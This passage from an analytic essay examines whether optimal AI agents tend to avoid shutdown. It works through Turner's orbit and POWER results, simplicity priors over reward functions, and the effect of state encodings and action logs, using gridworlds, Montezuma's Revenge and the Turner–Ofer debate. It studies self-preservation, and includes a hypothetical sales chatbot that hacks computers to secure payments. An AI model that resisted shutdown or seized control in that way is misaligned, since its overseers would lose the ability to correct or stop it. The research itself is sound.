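For ε = 1/1,000, U's programs need only ten extra bits on the dogmatic machine. The dogmatic machine's programs need more extra bits on U, but K(π) adds little when π is "do nothing", which is about as simple as a policy can be.

### What carries over from environments to rewards

Leike and Hutter's priors range over environments. AIXI has a fixed goal and is uncertain about what the world will do. The claim about power-seeking instead concerns a known environment and a prior over reward functions. Some steps in Leike and Hutter's argument still work in that setting.

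The mixing lemma applies here in full, because it doesn't depend on what the hypotheses describe. The shutdown machine is an instance, with the shutdown reward in place of ρ, q = 2^−k and q′ = 1 − 2^−k.

The indifference prior can be adapted by permuting states instead of flipping actions. Let φ be the exchange of states from the orbit result. The new machine reads one extra bit, runs the rest of its input on U, and applies φ to the resulting reward function if the extra bit is 1. Flipping the first bit of any program for R now gives an equally long program for φR, so R and φR have the same weight. Since φ sends every member of NPS to a different member of PS, PS weighs at least as much as NPS. The claim that Turner could not prove for machines in general is therefore true for a machine that lengthens descriptions by at most one bit.

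For the robot, three extra bits are enough to choose among all six permutations of the states, with two of the eight codes left unused. Every member of an orbit then has the same weight, so the orbit count applies directly. Among reward functions that aren't indifferent, those that favour staying on have at least two thirds of the weight. An environment with a thousand states would need about 8,500 extra bits.

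The dogmatic prior doesn't apply here, because it works through an agent's beliefs about actions it has not tried, and in a known environment the agent already knows what those actions do. The result is also weaker for rewards on states, because the choice of machine only changes the weights on reward functions that exist. No reward function on Dock, Workshop and Off makes shuttling forever between Dock and Workshop the only optimal behaviour, so no prior over such functions can make that behaviour probable.

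The result about "do nothing" has a rough counterpart in Turner's POWER measure, which was 3/4 at Dock and 1/2 at Off for uniformly drawn rewards. That gap nearly disappears if we instead draw the rewards from V's prior with k = 10, keeping only reward functions with values between 0 and 1. For the shutdown reward, an optimal robot gets the full reward of 1 at every future step whether it starts in Dock or Off. Only the other reward functions can give the two states different values, and they have at most 0.1% of the weight, so shutting the robot down lowers its POWER by at most 0.001.

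Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds an example with no counterpart for rewards. It concerns a computable approximation to AIXI that uses a policy only after finding a proof that the policy doesn't overstate its own value. The thesis defines a machine that first spends a limited number of steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine gives the same output as U for every program. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent, which relies on proofs, can never verify any policy. Description lengths don't change, so a simplicity prior over rewards wouldn't change either.

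### A total that is finite in one language and infinite in another

A more recent example concerns intrinsic rewards, which designers give an agent for exploring rather than for completing a task. One kind is compression progress. The agent keeps a record of everything it has done and seen, and a model that helps to compress the record. After each new observation it may change the model, and its reward is the number of bits the change saves in describing the record so far. This count includes both the length of the model's own description and the length of the record's description given the model.

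In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett built two description languages for this reward. In both, L ones followed by p run p on an ordinary machine, the same device as in V. They differ in their shortest programs:

- In the first language, the program 0 copies the model, provided the model isn't empty. The cheapest model is then the entire record. Each new observation makes the old copy out of date, so after the first step every update saves at least one bit. The total reward is infinite for every policy.
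- In the second language, 0 outputs an empty string and 10 copies the model. An empty model now costs one bit less than a copy of the record, and it stays the cheapest however long the record becomes. The agent gains once from correcting its starting model, if that wasn't empty, and never again. The total is finite for every policy.

The second language makes the description of copying one bit longer and that of the empty string much shorter, and leaves everything else unchanged. Each description length changes by a bounded amount, but the reward sums differences in length over an endless run, so saving one bit per step adds up without limit. A bound on the change in each description therefore doesn't settle the total reward, just as it doesn't settle the odds of power-seeking.

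Viteri and colleagues note that they chose the second language deliberately and that the total may not be finite in other languages. Their main theorem about compression progress, by contrast, holds for every fixed language. It concerns an agent with two buttons, one that reveals an unknown fact and one that produces a meaningless random bit. For any given language, the buttons can be wired so that some policy with the highest possible total reward presses the meaningless one, though the wiring may differ between languages.

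*Realism about the external world* (2026) similarly counts a claim as a prediction of a theory built on universal machines only if the claim holds for every choice of machine. By that standard, the theory of simplicity priors makes no prediction about whether a simple goal will probably favour keeping options open, since V and W yield opposite results.

### The reply that such machines are contrived

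An obvious objection is that nobody would use V, because its first k programs all do the same thing and the only reason to include them is to obtain the answer they give. Leike and Hutter concede the same about their own machines. They call the indifference machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits, and they hope their examples will help others identify a natural machine. Under the measure in *Universal Intelligence*, the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but the paper says that for simple agents it was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices".

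The reply first needs a rule that excludes V without mentioning shutdown. The obvious candidate, requiring short compilers in both directions, does not exclude V if it permits compilers of a few hundred bits, because the shutdown reward and a small k add few bits to either compiler. The exception is when U itself is very long to describe. Leike and Hutter object more fundamentally that a compiler is short or long only relative to some machine, so the rule needs a reference machine before it can choose one. Proposals for defining a natural machine directly have their own difficulties.

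A rule against built-in goals would exclude V, but it might also exclude useful languages. A robot's control software could reasonably have a one-word command for switching off but need a longer expression for staying on. A language that used those commands to describe goals would share some of V's bias, even though nobody had introduced the bias to support an argument.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing the influence of the machine by placing a large body of prior knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the data. This succeeds against V because its short programs print only the shutdown reward, so they are excluded once the output must begin with a scientific library. But a small change to V restores the problem. Let 0, 10, 110 and so on each be followed by a program p, and let the machine print p's output and then the shutdown reward. For large enough k, shutdown again has nearly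 all the weight, whatever library comes first.

Another option is for everyone to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice people can settle on because each expects the others to make it. Individuals could still write in their preferred languages by supplying interpreters. If several machines are in common use, the agreed one can contain a pointer to each, so its prior is at least a fixed fraction of each of theirs.

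Agreeing on a machine makes the numbers definite, and a fixed fraction is enough for that work's purpose of bounding prediction errors, but not for comparing goals. Suppose the agreed machine only runs V or W, with a pointer of 1 bit for V and 5 bits for W, and that k = 10 for both. Then the odds favour shutdown by about 16 to 1. Swapping the pointers reverses the odds, so the result now depends on the pointer lengths, as it previously depended on the choice between V and W.

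Even a satisfactory rule would leave many machines, and the reply works only if they give similar odds. The two-way inequality is unlikely to show this, since Kolmogorov expected description lengths on reasonable machines to match only to within hundreds of bits. But the inequality describes the worst case. A change of machine that lengthens every description by 100 bits leaves the odds unchanged, and switching between natural machines might change description lengths in PS and NPS by nearly the same amount. Supporting that would take evidence about these two groups of reward functions, comparable to the observation about simple agents in *Universal Intelligence*.

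Finally, someone has to establish the odds that simple goals favour power-seeking on at least one natural machine. Dismissing V removes a counterexample to the claim that they do so on every machine, but it gives no reason to believe they do so on any particular one. Turner's bound applies to natural machines, but it doesn't guarantee power-seeking a majority there either. W is as contrived as V, so its 99.9% for staying on doesn't establish the odds on a natural machine.

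## One gridworld described in several ways

Someone would choose the machine V only to make a point, but every simulation needs a state encoding, and programmers choose one for reasons unrelated to power-seeking. A small gridworld illustrates how much depends on that choice.

A robot moves on a 4×4 grid. At each step it can stay in its cell, move to a neighbouring cell or switch itself off, and once off it stays off. The 16 cells and Off make 17 states. The robot maximises long-run average reward, so the rewards it collects along the way don't matter, and the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there.

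### Goals that reward a single state

Suppose every goal gives reward 1 in one state and 0 in all others. There are 17 such goals, and they form a single orbit. Shutdown is best only under the goal that rewards Off, so the other 16, or 94.1% of the orbit, favour staying on.

To weight the goals by simplicity, give each state a name made of 0s and 1s, and let the name of the rewarded state be the description of the goal. (The rest of the description is the same for every goal, so it cancels.) Let the names form a complete prefix code, which means that they are self-delimiting, like the programs earlier, and leave no room for a further name. Then we can draw a goal by tossing a coin and writing down 0s and 1s until they spell a name. A name of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, and the probabilities add up to exactly one. If Off has a name of L bits,

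P(the robot avoids shutdown) = 1 − 2^−L.

| Encoding | L | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit says whether the robot is on, and four more bits give the cell | 1 | 50% |
| All 17 states have equal weight | log₂ 17, about 4.09 | 94.1% |
| Off has a long name, such as an error code | 10 | 99.9% |

The middle row is an idealisation, since 17 isn't a power of two. The nearest real code has fifteen four-bit names and two five-bit names, which gives 93.8% if Off has a four-bit name and 96.9% if it has a five-bit name.

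The probability can't fall below a half here, because every name has at least one bit. Under V it fell far below a half because the shutdown reward had several programs. An ordinary but wasteful file format can also push it that low. Suppose the software writes 0 for Off, and for a cell writes 1 followed by a full byte for each coordinate. Each cell then takes 17 bits, and most strings that begin with 1 name nothing. Among the strings that name a state, the sixteen cells together have 1/4,097 of the weight, or about 0.02%. The effect would be smaller on a universal machine, because a short program could fill in the unused part of each byte, but that program would also take some bits.

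The formula includes neither the names of the cells nor their number. If the grid grows to 1,024 × 1,024 and Off keeps its one-bit name, each cell's name lengthens from 5 bits to 21, but the million cells still share half the weight, as the sixteen did. The probability of avoiding shutdown stays at 50%, while the share of the orbit that favours staying on rises from 94.1% to 99.9999%.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that the orbit result can be stronger when there are several exchanges of states instead of one. In a small example, they raised the guaranteed share of every orbit that avoids shutdown from the original theorem's one half to three quarters. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions on states makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. With a simplicity weighting, extra options raise the probability of avoiding shutdown only if the name of Off gets longer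 as the grid grows, which happens if all states have names of about the same length but not if Off is a flag.

Splitting the shutdown state has the reverse effect on orbit counts, as it did with the ten warning lights. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the orbit result favours entering it. On the 4×4 grid, if 64 Dreamland states replace Off, only 16 of the 80 members of the orbit, or 20%, favour staying out. But if the name of every Dreamland state is a 0 followed by six more bits, the Dreamland states together have the same weight that Off had, and the probability of staying out is still 50%.

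Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. He points out that this reply abandons the counting argument, because we can then predict little about what the agent will do from the number of shutdown states. Giving the Dreamland states a common first bit also makes their number irrelevant. But someone has to decide that these 64 states should share a first bit, and an encoding that treats all 80 states alike gives the same answer as the orbit.

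### Goals written in coordinates

Designers usually write a reward as a formula using quantities in the state, rather than rewarding a single state, so Off needs values for those quantities too. If the columns x and the rows y are numbered from 0 to 3, the formulas x, −x, y and −y each reward the robot for being near a different edge, and they are almost equally short. Whether each one favours shutdown depends on the position the software records for a robot that is off.

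| Position recorded for Off | x | −x | y | −y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | Stay on | Shut down | Stay on | Shut down |
| (4, 4) | Shut down | Stay on | Shut down | Stay on |
| (1, 2), an interior cell | Stay on | Stay on | Stay on | Stay on |
| (0, 0), a corner | Stay on | Tie | Stay on | Tie |
| Last position, with a separate on/off flag | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

If Off is given the coordinate −1, which programmers often use to mean "nowhere", the reward −x gives 1 per step in Off and at most 0 in any cell, so the robot shuts down. If Off has the coordinates of an interior cell, some cell at the edge always gives a higher reward. If the software instead keeps the robot's last position and only changes a flag, the robot can walk to the right-hand edge, switch off there, and receive 3 per step forever, the same as if it stayed on. That encoding has 32 states, since the robot can be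 on or off in any of sixteen cells. It also allows two more short rewards, "1 if on" and "1 if off", which favour opposite choices.

With a single Off state, at most two of the four rewards can favour shutdown. If Off has a higher x than every cell, it has a lower −x than every cell. More generally, if shutdown is strictly the best outcome under a reward function R, it is strictly the worst under −R, so −R favours staying on. A change of sign can therefore replace the exchange of states in the proof of Turner's lower bound, as long as the option-closing action is shutdown and the agent maximises average reward. Unlike the exchange, a minus sign takes the same few bits in every environment and under every encoding of the states. If R favours staying on, −R may favour it too, because −R favours shutdown only if Off is the worst outcome under R. With Off recorded as an interior cell, for example,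 all four rewards favour staying on, even though each is the negative of another.

When Off is (−1, −1), the reward −x gives 1 to Off and gives 0, −1, −2 and −3 to four cells each. The orbit of −x contains the 1,072,071,000 reward functions made by rearranging those values among the states. In 16/17 of them, the single 1 lands on a cell, so the robot stays on. But only two functions in the orbit, −x and −y, have the form ax + by + c, and both favour shutdown.

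### Exchanges that are cheap in only one encoding

The encoding can also greatly change the constant in Turner's lower bound. In the Minesweeper analogy, each tile is stored as a pair of coordinates, so describing a reflection of the board across its diagonal takes only a few bits, whatever the board's size.

If the tiles are numbered at random, the reflection becomes a list of pairs with no visible pattern. On a 4×4 board, it pairs twelve tiles and leaves four alone. There are 18,918,900 ways to do that, so specifying the right one typically takes about 24 bits. On a 100×100 board, it takes about 59,000 bits. On the larger board, the reflection therefore guarantees only that the mines get at least about 2^−59,000 of the weight of the safe tiles, although a mine may well be as easy to name directly as a safe tile.

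Turner and Ofer disagreed about a similar case, in which a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately because that would reduce the robot's options. Ofer replied that if each state has a bit for whether the vase is broken, flipping this bit turns every reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, and leaves reward functions that don't depend on the bit unchanged. Ofer concluded that most reward functions either don't depend on the vase or favour breaking it.

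Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase *immediately*. The robot can break an intact vase later, but it can't repair a broken one. Turner came to think that both of them had made a correct point. Ofer's flip compares the states in which the robot might end up, where broken and intact vases are evenly matched. Turner's argument compares the options that remain after the next action. If the robot maximises average reward and can always return to the vase, it loses nothing by waiting, even if it wants the vase broken.

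The on/off flag in the gridworld behaves the same way when the software keeps the last position. Flipping the flag swaps every "on" state with the "off" state at the same position, and a robot that is on can always switch off later. So neither "on" nor "off" is favoured as a final state, even though only a robot that is on still has a choice.

Ofer's flip takes only a short program because the encoding reserves a bit for the vase. The instruction "flip bit 5" is short however large the room is, so under a simplicity prior, the total weight of the goals that favour an intact vase can't be very far from the total weight of those that favour a broken one. Suppose the robot can stand in sixteen places, which gives 32 states, and the states are numbered at random instead. The program then has to specify which intact state goes with which broken one, and there are about 1.9 × 10^17 ways to pair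 up 32 states. The flip now takes about 57 bits, so the guarantee that the two weights are close is weaker by a factor of roughly 10^17. The weights may still be close, since a random numbering has no bias towards either side, but the flip can't be used to show that.

### Rewards built from chosen features

Turner listed a related problem among the limitations of the 2021 work. In practice, people reward features of the environment, such as the dots eaten in Pac-Man, but the permuted rewards need not be expressible using those features. For example, almost none of the billion rearrangements of −x is a formula in the robot's coordinates.

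Turner and Tadepalli deal with this by fixing a set of allowed reward parameters and counting only the permutations that stay inside the set. They prove, roughly, that if every allowed setting that favours outcomes A can be permuted into n different allowed settings that favour outcomes B, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. Different starting settings must also lead to different permuted settings, so that none is counted twice.

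Whether this helps in the gridworld depends on what we permute. Let Off be (−1, −1) and allow only the rewards x, −x, y and −y. If we permute the rewards of states, the only other allowed reward we can get from −x is −y, which also favours shutdown. The condition fails, so the theorem does not apply. If we instead treat the four directions as four features, exactly one of which earns a reward, permuting the features can turn −x into x. All four rewards are then in one orbit, and two of them favour staying on.

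Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, and the other kinds of item are elsewhere. They ask whether an agent rewarded for what the screen shows at step 1,000 will have left the first room by then.

They first allow any reward for any screen. Far more screens require leaving the room than can appear without leaving it, so the orbit count favours leaving by a very large factor. But as they acknowledge, a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a human. They then restrict the reward to four features:

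reward = a₁ × keys + a₂ × swords + a₃ × torches + a₄ × amulets.

The item counts come from the inventory on the final screen, and the permutations now act on the four item weights instead of the screens. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while an agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Staying can therefore be best only if a key is worth at least as much as any other item. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three in turn gives three settings that favour leaving, so at least three times as many permutations favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli state this for all weights, but the central step of their proof covers only positive ones.

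For positive weights, the advantage of leaving is greater than three to one. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent that explores the next few rooms can finish with both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone whenever swords have positive weight. Since the first room has only one item, an optimal agent leaves under *every* permutation of positive weights.

The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose a designer kept the same game and rooms but instead chose three features found only in the first room and one found only outside, and the agent could finish with just one of them. If the four weights are different, the agent goes for the feature with the highest weight, which is the outside one in only a quarter of the permutations.

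Features do make the exchanges short to describe. Choosing which of three weights to exchange with the key's takes about 1.6 bits, plus a little code for the exchange, however many screens are possible. The program that reads the inventory from the screen may be long, but all the rewards built from the inventory use the same program, so its length cancels when we compare them. In this language, Turner's lower bound would have a small constant. However, the bound would compare only goals that can be written in terms of the four items, which a designer chose by hand, whereas a trained network learns its own features.

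A feature's weight also has no effect until the learning algorithm encounters that feature. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm that scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published experiments. They infer that it never picked up even the first key. If so, every choice of the four weights would have given it zero reward at every step, and so produced the same behaviour. They expect the weights to matter much more for algorithms that explore better, such as Go-Explore. For DQN in this game, neither the simplicity of a reward nor the number of its permutations that favour leaving affects whether the trained agent leaves the room.

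## Adding a record of past actions to the state

The encodings of the gridworld differed in how they named the robot's situation and in how finely they divided it. An encoding can also add information to the state that doesn't affect what the robot can do. In 2021 Ofer, the commenter who had examined Turner's proofs, used such an addition to argue that POWER depends on arbitrary choices made in designing the states.

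### An unread blog

Ofer's example was a student deciding whether to take a gap year before college. Suppose the student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the text of the blog is part of the state. Two courses of action that would otherwise lead to the same state now lead to different ones, because the blog differs. If the student always has the same number of actions to choose from, the states form a regular tree, in which every state branches into the same number of new ones and branches never rejoin.

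Any two states at the same depth in the tree have identical trees below them. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, those two states have equal POWER. So no action leads to more POWER than another action from the same state, even if the choice would matter a great deal to an ordinary student. In a finite tree, POWER still falls with depth because fewer choices remain.

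The robot on the 4×4 grid can have a log too. It has six buttons: stay, the four directions and off. Pressing a direction at a wall leaves the robot where it is. The state includes the list of presses so far, and after 50 presses the state stops changing. Since the robot maximises long-run average reward, its best plan is to produce whichever final list has the highest reward.

The tree is regular only if the record of past actions keeps growing after shutdown, as if the robot were still acting. If the record stops at shutdown, the results are very different.

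| What the state contains | Share of orbit for which shutting down at once is optimal | Share of orbit for which the robot ends up off |
|---|---|---|
| Cell or Off | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus a log that stops at shutdown | about 1 in 10^35 | 20% |
| The same, plus a log that continues after shutdown | 16.7% | 99.99% |

With the continuing log, each of the six buttons is the best first press for exactly a sixth of the orbit. The robot nearly always ends up off because almost every list of 50 presses includes the off button. With the log that stops, only one final list begins with off, while about 10^35 begin with something else. So the continuing log removes the tendency to avoid immediate shutdown, while the log that stops makes it overwhelming. The grid and the buttons are the same in all three rows.

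### Turner's answer and Shimi's reply

Turner replied in a 2021 essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, titled *MDPs are not subjective* on Turner's own site. Turner had once agreed with Ofer's objection but now thought it was wrong. An agent's designers decide what inputs it receives and what outputs it can produce, and the world then determines which inputs follow which outputs. If the next input depends only on the present input and action, the designers' choices and the world together fix the whole Markov decision process except the reward.

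Turner's example was Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single game-over state. Turner accepted that optimal policies would tend to die immediately if this state were really five googolplex different states, as a critic might claim. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) But that is a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. The software would need about 3 × 10^100 bits to tell that many states apart, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

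A log is harder to dismiss on factual grounds. A record of fifty presses of six buttons fits into 17 bytes, and the standard description of text generation by a language model already includes a complete log. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt followed by all the tokens (pieces of words) generated so far, and an action as the next token. Each action is appended to the state until a special end token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. The reward depends on the prompt and the completed response.

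Like the log in the second row of the table, this one ends when the response ends. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, including the end token, and a response can contain at most one other token. Then there are 50,000 possible responses, one of which is empty. If all their rewards are different, ending at once is best for only one in 50,000 members of an orbit. Allowing longer responses makes this fraction smaller. By the orbit count, the model has a very strong tendency to keep writing, even though another token gives it no money, computing time or influence over anyone.

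Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with the argument for it. Shimi said that once somebody has chosen the interface between agent and world, the world determines the rest, but "that just means the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". For example, Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Death and survival would then have one final state each, and avoiding the ghost would no longer count as power-seeking.

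Shimi thought practical concerns would limit which encodings designers choose. Designers want few states because a smaller representation is easier to work with, which counts against Ofer's blog. They also want enough detail for good play, and the three-state Pac-Man has too little. Shimi doubted that a single encoding balances these aims perfectly, but expected encodings that come close to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

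Turner replied that making a prediction does not require a uniquely correct encoding. One can take the underlying environment, list the encodings that designers might supply, assign a distribution of goals to each, and work out what the theory predicts. Turner found it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice.

This procedure is better than choosing an encoding arbitrarily, because which encoding an agent uses is a matter of fact, even if we are uncertain about it. If the agent exists, we can inspect its inputs. If nobody has built it yet, the forecast is an average over encodings, weighted by how likely designers are to use each one. If logs that stop and logs that continue are both likely, the average includes their opposite results. The procedure also needs a distribution of goals for each encoding, and the designer's choice of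 what the agent receives doesn't determine which language to use for a simplicity prior.

### The pixel-flipping world

Later in 2021, Turner worked out how much the tendency to stay alive depends on what a goal can refer to. In Turner's example, an agent watches a small black-and-white image and must flip one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects the image. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control to the end.

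Suppose the image has 2×2 pixels, so the agent has four actions. If the agent survives the first move, it has 49 choices left, which can produce 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) different sequences of images. If it dies, only one sequence is possible. Swapping the death sequence with each of the others in turn shows that, for every goal over sequences of images, at least 10^29 out of every 10^29 + 1 permuted versions favour surviving or are indifferent.

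Now suppose the goal is a reward function on states and the agent maximises long-run average reward. Each state contains the current image, the time, and whether the agent is alive. The agent remains in its final state forever, so only that state affects the average. Turner counted 16 possible final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, which gives a guaranteed share of 16/17.

| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Permuted goals that favour surviving |
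|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17, or 94.1% |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | about 3 × 10^29 | at least 10^29/(10^29 + 1) |
| The images and the agent's actions | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | as many as favour dying |

(The first row is slightly too high if the agent really must flip a pixel at every step. Fifty flips always change an even number of pixels overall, so a living agent can reach only 8 of the 16 images. The share is then 8/9, or 88.9%.)

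In the last row, a dead agent's useless actions still count as part of its history. Each of the two first moves therefore leads to 4^49 possible histories, and an exchange can pair each history that follows one move with a history that follows the other. For every goal, the number of permuted versions that strictly favour dying equals the number that strictly favour surviving. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for goals of this kind will tend to look like random twitching.

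The difference arises because exchanging histories can turn an allowed goal into one that isn't allowed. A goal that ignores actions must give the same value to all 4^49 histories in which the agent dies at the start, because they show the same images. Exchanging those histories one by one with histories in which the agent survives usually produces a goal that gives different values to the histories in which it dies, and so depends on actions. Excluding such goals therefore breaks the symmetry between dying and surviving.

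Turner also pointed out that a goal over images and actions becomes a goal over images alone if each image displays the agent's previous action. With four possible actions, this takes two extra bits per image. Adding those two bits replaces a guarantee of about 10^29 to one with an even split, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of encoding matters little in practice.

The problem also arises when rewards don't add up over time. Tarsney uses finite decision trees in which an agent can have any utility function over the final outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether two paths that leave the world in the same condition lead to one outcome or two.

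### What the logger changes

Ofer thought it made no sense that an action logger, which influences nothing, could stop instrumental convergence from applying. One could add such a logger to any environment, however large, without changing what helps or hinders an agent's plans.

Turner answered that adding the log keeps the old goals but introduces many new ones. Suppose most goals in the original environment favour avoiding shutdown. Each original goal carries over to the new environment as a goal that doesn't depend on the log, and it still favours the same behaviour. If we draw only from these goals, the tendency to avoid shutdown remains. It disappears when we spread probability evenly over all reward functions on the new states, since nearly all of these depend on the log.

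The new goals also make it very easy to reward arbitrary behaviour. A designer can make an agent perform any series of actions by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that series and 0 otherwise. Turner challenged Ofer to do something similar without a log, by writing a reward on Pac-Man's game states for which the optimal policy, at a discount rate close to 1, starts by circling the level counterclockwise. Such rewards exist, but they seem harder to specify.

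Ofer replied that the log was not special, since a security camera in the robot's room would serve as well if its recording was part of the state. Turner saw an important difference between the two. A robot that has been blown up can no longer affect the camera's recording, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction still apply, whereas the action logger "supernaturally" keeps recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists. These are the two kinds of log in the gridworld table.

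Ofer suggested a way for a log to continue without anything supernatural. Instead of being destroyed, the robot is locked in a small box, where it can move but can't affect anything outside. For most purposes this is equivalent to destroying it, but a record of its movements could still grow. Whether the count favours avoiding the box then depends on whether the state includes what happens inside it.

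A similar question came up about a sales chatbot whose state is the conversation so far. If the state includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER is constant. Turner agreed and didn't see a problem, because nothing in that model can change the chatbot's ability to produce text. Ofer was thinking of a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments. If it were capable enough, it might find a message that hacks the customer's computer and eventually takes control of many others to secure the payments. Turner replied that this was one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions.

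Ofer answered that "most" should reflect how likely we are to encounter an AI system with each goal, rather than mean most of all possible reward functions. He added that this likelihood probably involves a simplicity prior.

### The price of mentioning the log

Turner agreed that the goals people might give an agent are highly structured, and for that reason still expected instrumental convergence in practice. Turner suggested a simplicity prior as a first approximation to that structure. Turner and Ofer disagreed about whether such a prior would still lead to instrumental convergence once the state included a log of past actions. Ofer held that few simple rewards use the log, which is a tiny part of a complex environment, so adding it should hardly affect most goals. Turner held that there are many simple ways to write rewards that use it.

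To compare these claims, suppose every description of a goal starts with a self-delimiting name for the part of the state the goal depends on. If the log's name is b bits long, goals that depend on the log have at most 2^−b of the prior. Suppose also that, of the weight on the other goals, 99% is on goals that favour keeping the robot on.

| b | Most weight that log goals can have | Overall share for staying on if log goals split evenly | Overall share if all log goals favour shutdown |
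|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 98.95% | 98.90% |
| 30 | about 10^−7 % | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Ofer is right about this language if the log has a long name. If the name is ten bits long, adding the log to the state barely changes the result, even if every goal that mentions the log favours shutdown. But adding a log with a one-bit name can eliminate the majority for staying on.

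A log can weaken an extreme tendency without reversing it. Suppose the other goals favour survival by 10^29 to one, as in the orbit count for sequences of images. If b is 10 and the log goals have their full share and split evenly between survival and death, those favouring death have 1/2,048 of the total weight. The odds for survival fall to about 2,047 to one. b would have to be around a hundred bits for the odds to stay roughly at 10^29 to one.

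Ofer also argued for discounting log goals because a goal that depends on many actions usually takes many bits to specify. In the pixel world, a particular sequence of 50 actions takes 100 bits, so a reward for performing exactly that sequence has a very small weight. But there are 2^100 such sequences, which cancels the factor of 2^-100 in each reward's weight, as happened with the many exchanges in Turner's lower bound. Together, the rewards have about the weight of the code they share, which names the log and compares it with a list.

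Turner used a similar construction in the thread where Shah retracted his claim about simplicity priors. A program can assign utility 1 to histories in which the agent takes a given action at a given time after a given series of events, and 0 to all others. Such a program exists for every action and time, and it is reasonably short. Turner therefore expected that a simplicity prior over goals that can mention actions would change the numbers but still produce no overall tendency towards power-seeking. This is plausible if all the goals under consideration refer to action histories, but it doesn't follow if most of the prior's weight is on goals that ignore them.

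A simplicity prior also doesn't guarantee that log goals split evenly. If a goal depends only on the log, swapping two buttons in the log's first entry gives a goal that favours the other button. Describing this swap takes only the names of the two buttons and a little code, whatever the size of the environment. Turner's lower bound therefore has a small constant here, but even a small constant allows a very uneven split. A language in which "off" is the default entry in an empty log could favour shutdown considerably.

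The size of b depends on similar choices. In software that stores a position, an on/off flag and a log as three named fields, names of equal length would take about 1.6 bits each. If the log is one blog among a billion objects the language can name, its name takes about 30 bits. A language may also let the log's name appear in several places in a description, and each place adds to the weight of log goals.

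A program's output may depend on the log even if the program never refers to it. Suppose the state is a single string of bits that includes the log. The goal "1 if the string contains an even number of 1s, otherwise 0" has a very short program, and its value depends on every press in the log. In this format, a program needs extra code to ignore the log, because it has to specify where the log begins and ends. Goals that depend on the log could then have most of the weight, and the limit of 2^−b no longer applies.

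A language model is a more practical case in which Ofer's reply fails. Its state consists of the prompt and a log of the tokens it has produced. A reward that ignores the log depends only on the prompt, which the model can't change, so it is the same for every response. Any reward that favours one response over another must therefore depend on the log, and whether the prior favours continuing to write depends entirely on which goals about the log are short. "Reward an empty response" is one of the shortest, even though the empty response is only one of a huge number of possible responses.

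### Does reversible physics already keep a log?

Ofer argued that a complex environment may not need a separate log, because the rest of the state may already record the agent's actions. If we can work out the agent's whole history of actions from each state it can reach, the states form a tree, just as they do with a separate log. Ofer held that any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets this condition, except where several actions have exactly the same effect.

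PBS's *Why Quantum Information Is Never Destroyed* defines a system as time-reversal symmetric if we can perfectly recover its starting state by applying its equations of motion to its state at any later time. The corresponding conservation law is conservation of information. If physics works this way, two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present.

Ofer's condition requires that the present state alone determine both the previous state and the action taken there. The images in the pixel world don't meet this condition, even though each action is reversible. As long as the agent is alive, it can undo any flip by flipping the same pixel again. But the image doesn't record what the agent did, since flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 gives the same image as the opposite order. We can recover the previous image from the present one only if we also know the action.

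A finite environment can satisfy this stronger condition only for a limited time. If the agent has k actions at each step, a complete record of n steps needs k^n distinct states. The pixel world has 16 images, so it can distinguish at most two successive choices among four actions. A physical room has vastly more states, but if their number is finite, the room can still record only a limited number of steps.

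The argument is stronger if the agent is part of a closed, deterministic system. Two runs in which it presses different buttons must then have differed before the press, perhaps in the agent's circuits. Under reversible laws, the two runs can never become identical afterwards. Even if somebody erases the log file, the information remains in the motion of the surrounding matter. But this departs from the usual model, in which an agent chooses its actions freely and the environment then responds. Turner and Ofer both recognised that placing the agent's computer inside the environment raised problems they had not resolved.

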